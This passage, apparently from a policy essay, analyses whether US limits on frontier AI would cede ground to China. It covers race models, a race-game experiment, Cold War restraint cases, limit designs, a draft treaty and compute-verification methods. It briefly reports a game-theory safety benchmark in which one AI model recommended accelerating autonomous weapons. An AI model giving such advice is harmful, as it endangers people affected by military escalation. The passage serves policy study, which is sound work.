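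| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the table, disaster is more likely with more teams and more enmity, and least likely when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. But adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger slightly. If skill matters four times as much as in the table, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against more rivals. More knowledge doesn't always add danger either. At enmity 0.5 in the table, teams are safer knowing everyone's skill than knowing only their own, though knowing nothing is still safest. American and Chinese companies publish test scores, so the last column is probably closest to their situation.

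In the same model, when skills are public, the leading team can maintain a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity. At enmity 1 that level equals its lead, which is Amodei's limit. At enmity 0.5 it is twice the lead, because the second team would rather lose to a careful winner than drop its own precautions to win. This rule assumes that teams choose safety levels once and that the winner takes everything, so it doesn't convert directly into months. But it suggests that Amodei's limit is right only if China regards an American victory as no better than disaster.

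*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) applies a related model to states. A government that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Publishing capabilities can therefore lower the risk if two states discover that they are far apart and compete less, or raise it if they discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, openness is safer than each state knowing only its own position, except where a small lead makes victory very likely. On this account, exaggerating China's progress to justify speed is dangerous even if nobody in Beijing believes it.

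In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that a lagging country that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile one close behind the leader will cut corners to win, so its catching up reduces the danger to both countries. A U.S. limit that let China catch up could therefore raise or lower the risk of an accident. The people who see the rivalry as most hostile have the most reason to expect the risk to fall, although they mainly fear domination.

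They also find that making a technology safer can be partly or wholly self-defeating, because countries respond by taking more risks. Suppose both countries are holding back in the middle column of the payoff table, and better safety methods cut the risk of catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.2 if one country races and from 0.5 to 0.4 if both do. Racing alone is now worth 3.2, so both countries race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 40 percent. Safety research still helps if the countries were going to race anyway, as the objector expects.

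*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a catastrophe much worse than defeat and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of one. They find that a mutual pause suits both countries if losing control would be bad enough, and that racing is most tempting when the two are almost level. The apparent conflict with the result about hostile laggards arises because the two models give the laggard different choices. In Roussel and colleagues' model a country can only race or pause, whereas in the model by Stafford and his co-authors it chooses how recklessly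 to use the technology it has.

One situation in Roussel's model is close to what objectors fear, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake. The leader knows this but pauses anyway, because it dreads a catastrophe and still expects to win. The argument that governments are moving towards a pause is weaker. It relies largely on open letters and polls, such as one in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe, and these provide little evidence about Beijing's position. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

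### Detecting a stop and pausing with a lead

Two recent models follow a race over time. Both are about firms, though the economists who built them think they might also apply to America and China.

In the first model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each advance until they decide to stop for good. Developing the technology creates a risk of disaster that ends only when both have stopped. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop before the danger goes too far. If a stop takes long enough to detect, the firms can end up racing forever because neither gains by stopping alone, and disaster is then certain.

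Faster detection doesn't always help when firms doubt each other. In one worked example, racing would bring disaster after a year on average (taking the model's unit of time as a year), and each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If a stop takes more than about 28 months to detect on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between seven and 28 months, each prefers to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rival of the kind that would stop will soon notice and follow.

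*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. Racing is the only stable outcome at low risk, and pacing, where both firms slow to the speed of safety research, is the only one at high risk. In between, either can be stable. Pacing is worthwhile only if the risk outweighs the profit growth both firms give up. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but in the simplest version of the model it can't rule out racing.

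In the stable form of pacing, the firm that is behind races at full speed, while the leader pauses at a chosen distance beyond what is safe until its rival or safety research catches up. If the two countries behaved this way, China would keep racing while America slowed, and the objector would cite this as proof that cooperation had failed. The leader accepts this because its rival will also pause once they are level. In the model, however, a leader that gives up its lead loses only profit. A government that feared invasion or domination would lose more, so the model is better evidence about companies than about states. The model also counts only lost profits as the harm from a disaster, which leaves out a reason for governments to be more careful than firms.

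Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that keeps its internal models secret until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by cheating. Limit B, the six-month release hold, would lengthen that period of secrecy unless developers also had to report what their internal models could do. Limit A, with its disclosure duties, might shorten it. Combining the two would therefore do more for mutual restraint than a hold alone.

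### What people do in a race game

Formal models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of ending the game, so games averaged nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

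A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people facing a maximum of 90 percent did not play more safely than those facing 60, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The payoffs may explain the first failure. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would get 59 units. A player who chose Unsafe just once would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 units, with a setback risk of only 10 percent even in the riskiest group. The game therefore rewarded a little cheating at every level of risk.

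The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Among players who had just played Safe and were level in the race, seeing the rival choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds of choosing Unsafe next. When both had just played Safe, each step of lead cut those odds by about a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant only after accounting for people's first-round choices. So there is stronger evidence that people respond to the rival's last move than to falling behind, despite the paper's title.

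This modestly supports the idea that visible restraint encourages restraint, but the researchers caution that the patterns don't establish cause. The experiment also doesn't show that reducing competition would make people safer, because every group faced the same competition. Each player's risk-taking endangered only that player, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model in which a developer that skips precautions endangers only itself. A misaligned AI would endanger both countries, so the experiment can't show whether people hold back when their own recklessness could destroy their rival as well. Governments also have voters, armies and intelligence agencies, which people playing online for small sums do not.

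*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, includes a scenario in which an AI model plays a defence minister deciding whether to speed up work on autonomous weapons. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate the work, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit it. These two answers are poor evidence of what a real minister would do, but a minister who asked both models for advice could get opposite recommendations.

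## Learning from earlier cases of one-sided restraint

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each held back in an arms race several times before a treaty required the other to do the same. Their leaders thought they were risking their countries, while players in an online race game risk only a small payment, so these cases are better evidence of how governments respond to a rival's restraint. Four facts about each case matter for the China objection: how large a lead the restrained side had, whether it could resume quickly, whether it could see what its rival was doing, and whether the rival also held back.

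| Case | Lead of the restrained side | Could it resume quickly? | Could it see the rival? | Did the rival follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | America ahead in warhead design | Underground in two weeks, in the air the next spring | Large tests yes, small underground ones perhaps not | Yes, for nearly three years |
| Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | America ahead overall | Yes | Yes | Yes, by treaty within eight weeks |
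| Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | No clear lead | Only slowly | No | On paper, with a secret programme |
| Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–87 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bush's nuclear initiatives, 1991 | America ahead | Bombers yes, destroyed warheads no | Only in part | Yes, within eight days |

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958, having just finished an intense series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked America and Britain to do the same. McDonnell (2023) points out in *Working with the Adversary*, a study based on declassified documents, that America was about to begin its own series, so the timing suited Moscow. Eisenhower went ahead with his tests, and the Soviets resumed in the autumn. A shared pause began only in November, after both countries had rushed through as many tests as they could.

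American officials thought they were ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, for example in how powerful a warhead they could build for its weight, but they disagreed about the effect of stopping nuclear tests. The Pentagon said stopping would put America at a disadvantage, while Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, thought it would help America because it was ahead.

The countries never turned the pause into a treaty, mainly because they could not agree on how to detect cheating. In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. New American data then suggested that the real threshold was about 20 kilotons, so Washington wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than Moscow would accept. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the new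 data were wrong, so an exaggerated fear of cheating helped prevent a treaty.

American intelligence concluded in April 1961 that the Soviets had probably not tested nuclear weapons in secret. Another assessment, the *Special National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, judged that they would find more tests useful but had no overriding technical need for them. They resumed testing anyway on 1 September, during the Berlin crisis, two days after announcing that they would. The United States tested underground two weeks later, but its hurried series produced little useful data, and it did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring.

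The objector can fairly say that Moscow chose when to resume testing and was better prepared to do so. But Washington was also looking for a way out. In June Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks while making the Soviets seem responsible. In July his defence secretary recommended preparing to test.

### Osgood's graduated steps and Kennedy's speech

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which set out a method he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A country first says that it intends to reduce tension. It then announces a small step, with a date, and invites its rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. It carries out the step on time even if the rival has promised nothing, and keeps taking small steps for a while even if the rival does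 not respond. Each step should be easy for the rival to check.

If the rival reciprocates, later steps can be larger and riskier. If it takes advantage, the country resists that move without escalating, then resumes its concessions. The country always keeps enough weapons to deter an attack, so no single step could be disastrous. Osgood thought each side's fear made the other look more hostile than it was, and that a long series of visible concessions would be hard to dismiss as a trick. If the rival only wants to win, the method can limit the damage but can't produce cooperation.

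In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Atmospheric tests are easy to detect from far away, so neither side needed inspectors.

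The speech probably sped up an agreement that was already within reach. America had proposed similar limited bans in 1959, 1961 and 1962, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and they had been exchanging secret messages. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, also thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty to isolate China, which was about to become a nuclear power. The treaty did little to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford say that it helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. It is therefore a closer precedent for banning one dangerous kind of AI testing than for pacing AI development.

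### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted research on them to defence. America destroyed its stockpile over the next few years, just after 25 years of work on the weapons had come to fruition, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. But he gave up less than this suggests. His science advisers had found that germs acted slowly, were unreliable in the field and added little to deterrence. He kept America's chemical weapons and its nuclear arsenal. He also did not sacrifice a clear lead, because the Soviet Union had advanced biological weapons by then too, as Tucker and Mahan (2009) note in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*.

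The renunciation helped produce a treaty. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how Moscow dropped its demand that a single treaty cover chemical and biological weapons. In 1972 Moscow signed a convention banning biological weapons alone.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. A nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat hid a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and in 1979 an anthrax leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60. The convention had no inspections, and the West knew little about the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

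Of the five cases, this one best supports the objection, because the rival publicly accepted the limit while secretly doing the opposite. American openness didn't help much. America published details of its research and invited the Soviet health minister to a converted weapons facility, but the director of a Moscow research institute later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did to prove them. Still, it is hard to see what America lost by stopping, since it already had a more reliable way to deter a biological attack.

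### Gorbachev's moratorium and Bush's initiatives

Gorbachev followed much of Osgood's advice when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, invited the United States to join him and extended the halt several times. The United States did not join, and it carried out more than 20 tests during the 19 months the halt lasted.

American leaders thought Moscow would give up little by halting its nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had almost finished modernising its nuclear forces, while America was in the middle of building a new generation. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests", so a joint halt would stop America from catching up. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct Reagan's missile-defence programme, and a 1986 Soviet document gives that suspicion some support. Gorbachev made matters worse by writing to Reagan only a day before announcing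 the halt publicly. Reagan's staff rushed out an offer to let Soviet experts observe an American test, and each government dismissed the other's offer as propaganda.

The two countries measured each other's tests in a joint experiment in 1988, and in 1990 they ratified two testing treaties signed in the 1970s. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the subject. It may have, but relations were also improving for other reasons.

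In 1991 the other side reciprocated much faster. A failed coup in Moscow that August made President George H. W. Bush worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September he announced that America would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from ships and attack submarines, whether or not Moscow did the same. Unlike Gorbachev in 1985, Bush had a diplomat brief his rival and then telephoned him before speaking on television. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes bomber crews taxiing their planes off alert the next morning, which left no American bombers on alert for the first time in over 30 years. Gorbachev announced matching cuts on 5 October.

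NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, says the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-92 led to the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons. The initiatives were not legally binding, and neither side could fully verify the other's cuts. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that Moscow's reasons for responding were similar to Washington's reasons for acting. Both probably wanted to save money, since a Soviet official estimated that the cuts would save 11 billion roubles, and Bush was trying to reduce a large deficit.

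### What made rivals follow

Rivals followed when they had their own reasons to stop. The Soviet Union in 1991 was short of money and had finished modernising its forces, while America in 1985 still had new weapons to test. Bidgood and Revill conclude that one-sided steps are more likely to work once weapons development has levelled off, though they caution that three cases can't establish a general rule. McDonnell studied a different set of three cases and found that nuclear cooperation lasts when neither side expects to gain on the other, both think in years or decades, and cheating is hard to hide.

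A country that can resume quickly takes less risk by holding back, but its restraint is also less convincing. Reagan's officials distrusted the 1985 moratorium partly because Gorbachev could end it at any time. Bidgood and Revill therefore recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. A country worried about losing its lead will want steps that require little and are easy to reverse, so it may have to choose between a limit that is safe to try and one that its rival believes.

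No country in these cases gave up something it thought would decide the contest. Kennedy could still test underground, Nixon gave up weapons his advisers thought had little use, and Bush gave up short-range nuclear weapons after precise conventional ones had proved effective in the Gulf War. Bush was also ready to act even if Moscow did nothing. The cases therefore support limits that are worth adopting even if the rival ignores them, and a testing and disclosure law is plausibly one. They are much weaker evidence for halting frontier training.

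### Choosing the case that suits the conclusion

Reagan's officials drew their lesson mainly from one case. Jack Matlock, who later became ambassador to Moscow, recalled that they remembered Khrushchev's return to testing and were determined "never to be taken in again". They overlooked the nearly three years in which the Soviets had apparently kept to the pause, and America's own plans to leave it. Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that America was free to test, so by 1961 Khrushchev was no longer bound by the original agreement.

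Supporters of restraint can make the same mistake with 1963 or 1991. Citing Kennedy's speech without mentioning the years of negotiation before it, or Bush's initiatives without mentioning the collapse of the Soviet Union, makes reciprocity look easier than it was. Accounts of Nixon's renunciation can mislead in either direction if they mention only the treaty or only Biopreparat.

Anyone who relies on one of these cases should be able to explain why the case that most weakens their argument doesn't apply. For opponents of restraint who cite 1961, that case is 1991, when the same rival made deep cuts without a treaty. Supporters who cite 1991 have to explain why China today is more like a nearly bankrupt Soviet Union than like Reagan's America.

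### Where the comparison with AI stops

On that question, China looks more like Reagan's America. Its labs are behind but improving quickly, and AI shows no sign of levelling off. If Washington asked Beijing to join a slowdown, Chinese officials could repeat Reagan's complaint that the leader wanted to stop before the follower had caught up. None of the five cases involved a Chinese response to American restraint, but a smaller, more recent case did. In 2022 America pledged not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched directly at satellites. In Bidgood and Revill's study, the analyst Tong Zhao describes China's reaction as negative.

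Another difference is that private companies develop AI. Eisenhower and Khrushchev controlled their countries' test programmes and could stop them with an order. An American president would have to restrain several competing companies, probably with new legal powers, and Beijing would have to restrain its own. Companies sometimes support restraint, as 54 space companies did by endorsing the pledge on satellite tests. But debris threatened those companies' business, whereas AI developers earn money from the technology that a limit would slow.

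Nuclear tests earned no revenue, and ending them or scrapping weapons could save money, whereas holding back a finished AI model for six months costs its developer six months of sales. In 1991, governments under pressure to cut spending therefore had a financial reason to match another country's restraint. AI companies and the governments that tax them don't have that reason.

Software is also easy to copy. The Soviets could steal warhead designs, but they couldn't buy access to American warheads and learn from them as Chinese labs learn from Claude. An American pause in AI would therefore slow China somewhat even if Beijing refused to cooperate, whereas an American pause in nuclear testing did not slow the Soviet Union. Easy copying also makes it harder to verify that a country has renounced AI. Nixon could destroy his biological weapons and show visitors a converted facility, but a company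 that deletes a model's weights can't prove that no copy remains.

The shortness of the American lead in AI may matter most. On the central estimates, a full halt would use up the lead in ten months. Khrushchev in 1963 and Gorbachev in 1991 responded well within that time, but the biological weapons treaty took more than two years, and Gorbachev's moratorium achieved little until after it ended. If America halted frontier training for 19 months and China did not join, China would be about six months ahead by the formula, though probably less in practice, because leading is harder than copying. A Cold War government could wait years for an answer because its nuclear arsenal protected it. That protection would be less certain if AI became as decisive as Aschenbrenner expects.

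## Designing a limit that depends on what China does

Congress can write a limit on AI that ends before China catches up, or one that starts only when China adopts a limit too. A conditional limit answers the China objection more directly than any estimate of the lead does, as long as someone can tell whether China has met the condition.

### A limit that ends when the lead gets short

The simplest design ends the limit when the American lead falls below a set number of months. Anthropic adopted a similar rule for itself in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

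That condition protects Anthropic from losing ground to a less careful rival. But it lifts the pledge when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. A close American competitor, such as OpenAI or Google, could release Anthropic from the pledge whatever China was doing. A national limit avoids this problem because it binds all the American companies.

Suppose Congress halts frontier training until America's lead over China falls below three months. On the central estimates, the lead starts at seven months and shrinks by 0.7 months for each month of the halt, so the halt would end after about 5.7 months.

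The clause would fail if it only compared the dates of models, because that would overstate the lead during a halt. After a 5.7-month halt, the best Chinese model would match an American one from 8.7 months earlier. The clause should subtract the length of the halt, which here leaves a lead of three months (8.7 minus 5.7). Under a cap on research, it would have to subtract the delay the cap had caused so far, which can only be estimated.

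Even with the right definition, nobody can measure the lead exactly. Suppose the official figure is off by a constant amount of up to two months in either direction. The table shows when a three-month trigger would end the halt, and when it would end a cap that shrinks the lead by 2.5 months a year, as halving research compute would at Parrack's rate.

| Official figure for the lead | True lead when the limit ends | Length of the halt | Length of the cap |
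|---|---|---|---|
| Two months too low | 5 months | 2.9 months | 10 months |
| Correct | 3 months | 5.7 months | 19 months |
| Two months too high | 1 month | 8.6 months | 29 months |

In the top row, a false alarm takes away half the time America could have spent on safety work. In the bottom row, a late alarm leaves America with a lead of only one month, and companies would need part of that month to restart their largest training runs.

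Errors may also change from one reading to the next. Suppose the true lead stays at four months and the government measures it every quarter. If each reading is equally likely to fall anywhere within two months of the truth, it has a one-in-four chance of being below three months, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 68 percent. Requiring two low readings in a row would cut that chance to 16 percent but delay the response to a true alarm by three months. During that delay, the lead would shrink by about 0.6 months under the cap and 2.1 months under the halt. The cap therefore leaves room to wait for a second reading, but under the halt, waiting would use up most of the margin.

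Congress could instead raise the trigger to five months, which guarantees a true lead of at least three. The halt would then last 2.9 months if the figure were correct and end immediately if it were two months too low.

The choice of test can matter even more than the error. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but more than four months behind on Epoch's. A three-month trigger would have ended the limit if tied to the first index, but not if tied to the second.

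A clause that lifts the limit if China catches up gives companies a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress. American companies that want to escape the limit gain by praising every Chinese release, and Chinese companies already gain customers by claiming to have caught up. Beijing, however, has a reason to understate its progress. If the tests covered only released models, it could keep the American limit in force by telling its labs to hold back their best ones.

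Congress can't remove these incentives, but it can choose the tests and the tester before the limit starts, keep the test questions private, and ignore results from the week of a release. The obvious tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for evaluating models. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and letting it place staff inside American labs. To find models that China hasn't released, the paper recommends that intelligence agencies collect information on Chinese lab executives, research leads and computer systems. If the limit lapses, it should be suspended rather than repealed, so that it can resume if the next results show a false alarm.

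### Matching limits and first steps

Under a matching promise, America adopts a limit if China adopts an equivalent one, and drops it if China does. The employees of the leading AI companies who signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* had something close to this in mind. Fortune quotes the letter as saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and the letter asks Washington to support an international effort to build them. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories reason that no single company or country can slow things down alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter asks only for preparation, not for slowing down now.

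The third step in Amodei's September plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, is also about matching. In November he restated it as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Neither version includes a limit that America should offer to match.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, takes up a request that Scott Alexander made of company leaders. Amodei should say whether he thinks an indefinite pause would be desirable if and only if every relevant party joined it, or whether he would reject even a joint pause. The request is a good way to find out how much a leader's opposition to a pause depends on China. Someone who would refuse a pause that also bound China has other reasons, and Amodei does give two, which are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

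American companies face a smaller version of the same problem among themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes each lab as unable to slow down alone. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website. Such an agreement would stop American labs from racing each other, but it would still be one-sided with respect to China.

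Osgood's Cold War method for moving first was to take a small step, announce it with a date and invite a reply. Anthropic took two small steps in November. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents the company's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The measures are addressed to Congress and rival companies more than to Beijing.

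A national first step could be the same size. If every American lab delayed its work by six weeks, the lead would shrink by about one month on the central estimates, so America would still be about six months ahead while it waited for China to respond. Chinese labs are behind and would resent being asked to stop there, but China could respond with a different step. Beijing could require its labs to publish tests for loss of control or to keep the weights of their most capable models private, and outsiders could easily see whether they had done either.

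### Paying for a limit with chip controls

The third way to protect the lead is to slow China by other means at the same time. Besides proposing legislation, Amodei supports limits on China's remote access to data centres and three bills, which thezvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Limit C halves American research compute, so controls would have to halve Chinese compute to restore the old ratio. The national advantage would then have to rise from 9:1 to 18:1. If Chinese compute would otherwise triple in a year (an invented figure), the controls would have to hold its growth to 50%, which means blocking three-quarters of the increase. That would be hard to achieve with controls that smugglers and foreign data centres have evaded for years, although the November rule on renting abroad is aimed at the biggest gap. No chip control could offset an open-ended halt, because the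 halt would cut further into the American lead the longer it lasted.

A law could delay the limit until the Commerce Department certified that the controls were working. That would protect the lead well, but it would give every opponent of the limit a reason to weaken the controls.

Fist and colleagues would tighten the controls too, but they don't think a wider lead removes the need for China's cooperation. They think a lead of more than two years is possible, but warn that theft could end it at any time and that dangerous abilities would eventually spread anyway.

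Pairing a limit with export controls makes it harder to get China to match the limit, because Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back. The controls may also be what Beijing most wants relaxed, which would make them the most valuable thing Washington could trade for a Chinese limit it could verify. Amodei would not trade them. That is consistent if he expects little from Beijing, but it leaves him with less to offer.

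### A treaty that gives up the lead

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants governments to sign a treaty halting the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, have drafted possible terms for such a treaty.

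*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Countries could keep using existing models. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper threshold is about a quarter of the computation DeepSeek used to train R1, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that was already ordinary in 2025.

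The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Running at about half their top speed, 16 of these chips would take roughly four years to reach the upper threshold but only about two weeks to reach the lower one. The limit would therefore make a large secret run on the permitted chips very slow, but not a small one.

The treaty also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at the lower threshold would match one at today's upper threshold in a little over four years, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Countries would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence to find banned work, which only thousands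 or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They think the lead is worth giving up because any country that built superintelligence too soon would endanger everyone. They also accept much of the China objection to acting alone, estimating that a U.S.-only pause might gain only about six months. Even a pact between the United States and China would have to be enforced elsewhere, because a third country could probably catch up in a couple of years.

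The draft treaty is weakest on enforcement. Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then try other ways of disrupting the project. If the violator were China, that could mean threatening a nuclear power. The treaty also leaves existing chips in place, so a country that withdrew could start training quickly. Scher and colleagues say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree, and they propose building up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency.

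Some members of Congress would act without waiting for a treaty. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. If a ban like that applied only in America and did not depend on what China did, the China objection would apply in full once Chinese labs got close.

### How each side could check the other

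The matching and treaty designs both need a way to detect cheating. Counting chips is the natural place to begin, because advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips and few companies make them. Fist and colleagues want the Commerce Department to require American chipmakers to know who their customers are and to keep a registry based on that information. The registry would help enforce export controls and verify an agreement, but it would be incomplete from the start because nobody knows how many smuggled chips China already has.

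The next step is to find the data centres. Countries can declare them, and intelligence agencies can look for undeclared ones using satellite images, infrared sensors, informants and supply-chain records. If governments needed an agreement before better technology was ready, Fist and colleagues expect they would have to rely on intelligence for much of the checking, as they did for nuclear treaties.

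Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder:

| Method | What it could show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Which work is running | Possible now, but intrusive |
| Meters on power use | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Promising in early tests, but a cheat might disguise the pattern |
| Secure features inside chips | Which code a chip ran | Limited versions exist |
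| Spot checks that repeat a sample of the work | Whether the declared work is the real work | Research |
| A trusted AI system that inspects secret data, gives a yes or no, and wipes its memory | Whether the other side broke a rule | Research; the other side might trick the AI |

Training draws more power than running a finished model, and draws it in large, coordinated peaks. A simple meter could therefore tell the two apart without revealing any secrets, as long as nobody tried to fool it.

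Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people in the world work on these techniques, and they call that count optimistic. They propose a consortium of government and industry to build test equipment and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching another team breaking them. Fist and colleagues concede that no contest can reproduce the skill of a hostile state's spies, and that foreign governments may distrust technology that Washington helped to build.

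The limits two countries could agree on depend partly on the state of verification technology. An inspector can confirm a total halt to training in a declared data centre fairly easily, because any training there would be a violation. Limit C would be harder to check, since it allows a limited amount of research. Reinforcement learning involves running the model repeatedly, so on a power meter it might look much like serving customers. A rule that allowed it only for making models safer may be impossible to verify even in principle, according to Fist and colleagues. They warn that without better technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

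### The talks since September

Besides the channel for reporting AI incidents, Trump and Xi agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would take the dialogue forward. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

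The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted their understanding about military decisions among the main achievements of the trip. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from China's state news agency, in which Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. No separate session of the dialogue seems to have been reported by the start of December. The public record therefore suggests that the exchange due by November was the leaders' meeting, and that it produced no published testing methods.

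The same day, Trump told the other Pacific leaders that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and won't allow anything that would control or stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This suggests he would reject a treaty like MIRI's, though he might accept a narrow bargain he made himself. The dispute over chip controls also remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

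Fist and colleagues had hoped the two governments would use their talks to write shared guidelines for automated AI research and begin discussing verification technology. Exchanging testing methods would be a start on the guidelines. Verification does not appear in the public accounts, though any matching limit on research would need it.

### Cheating, and waiting for the other side

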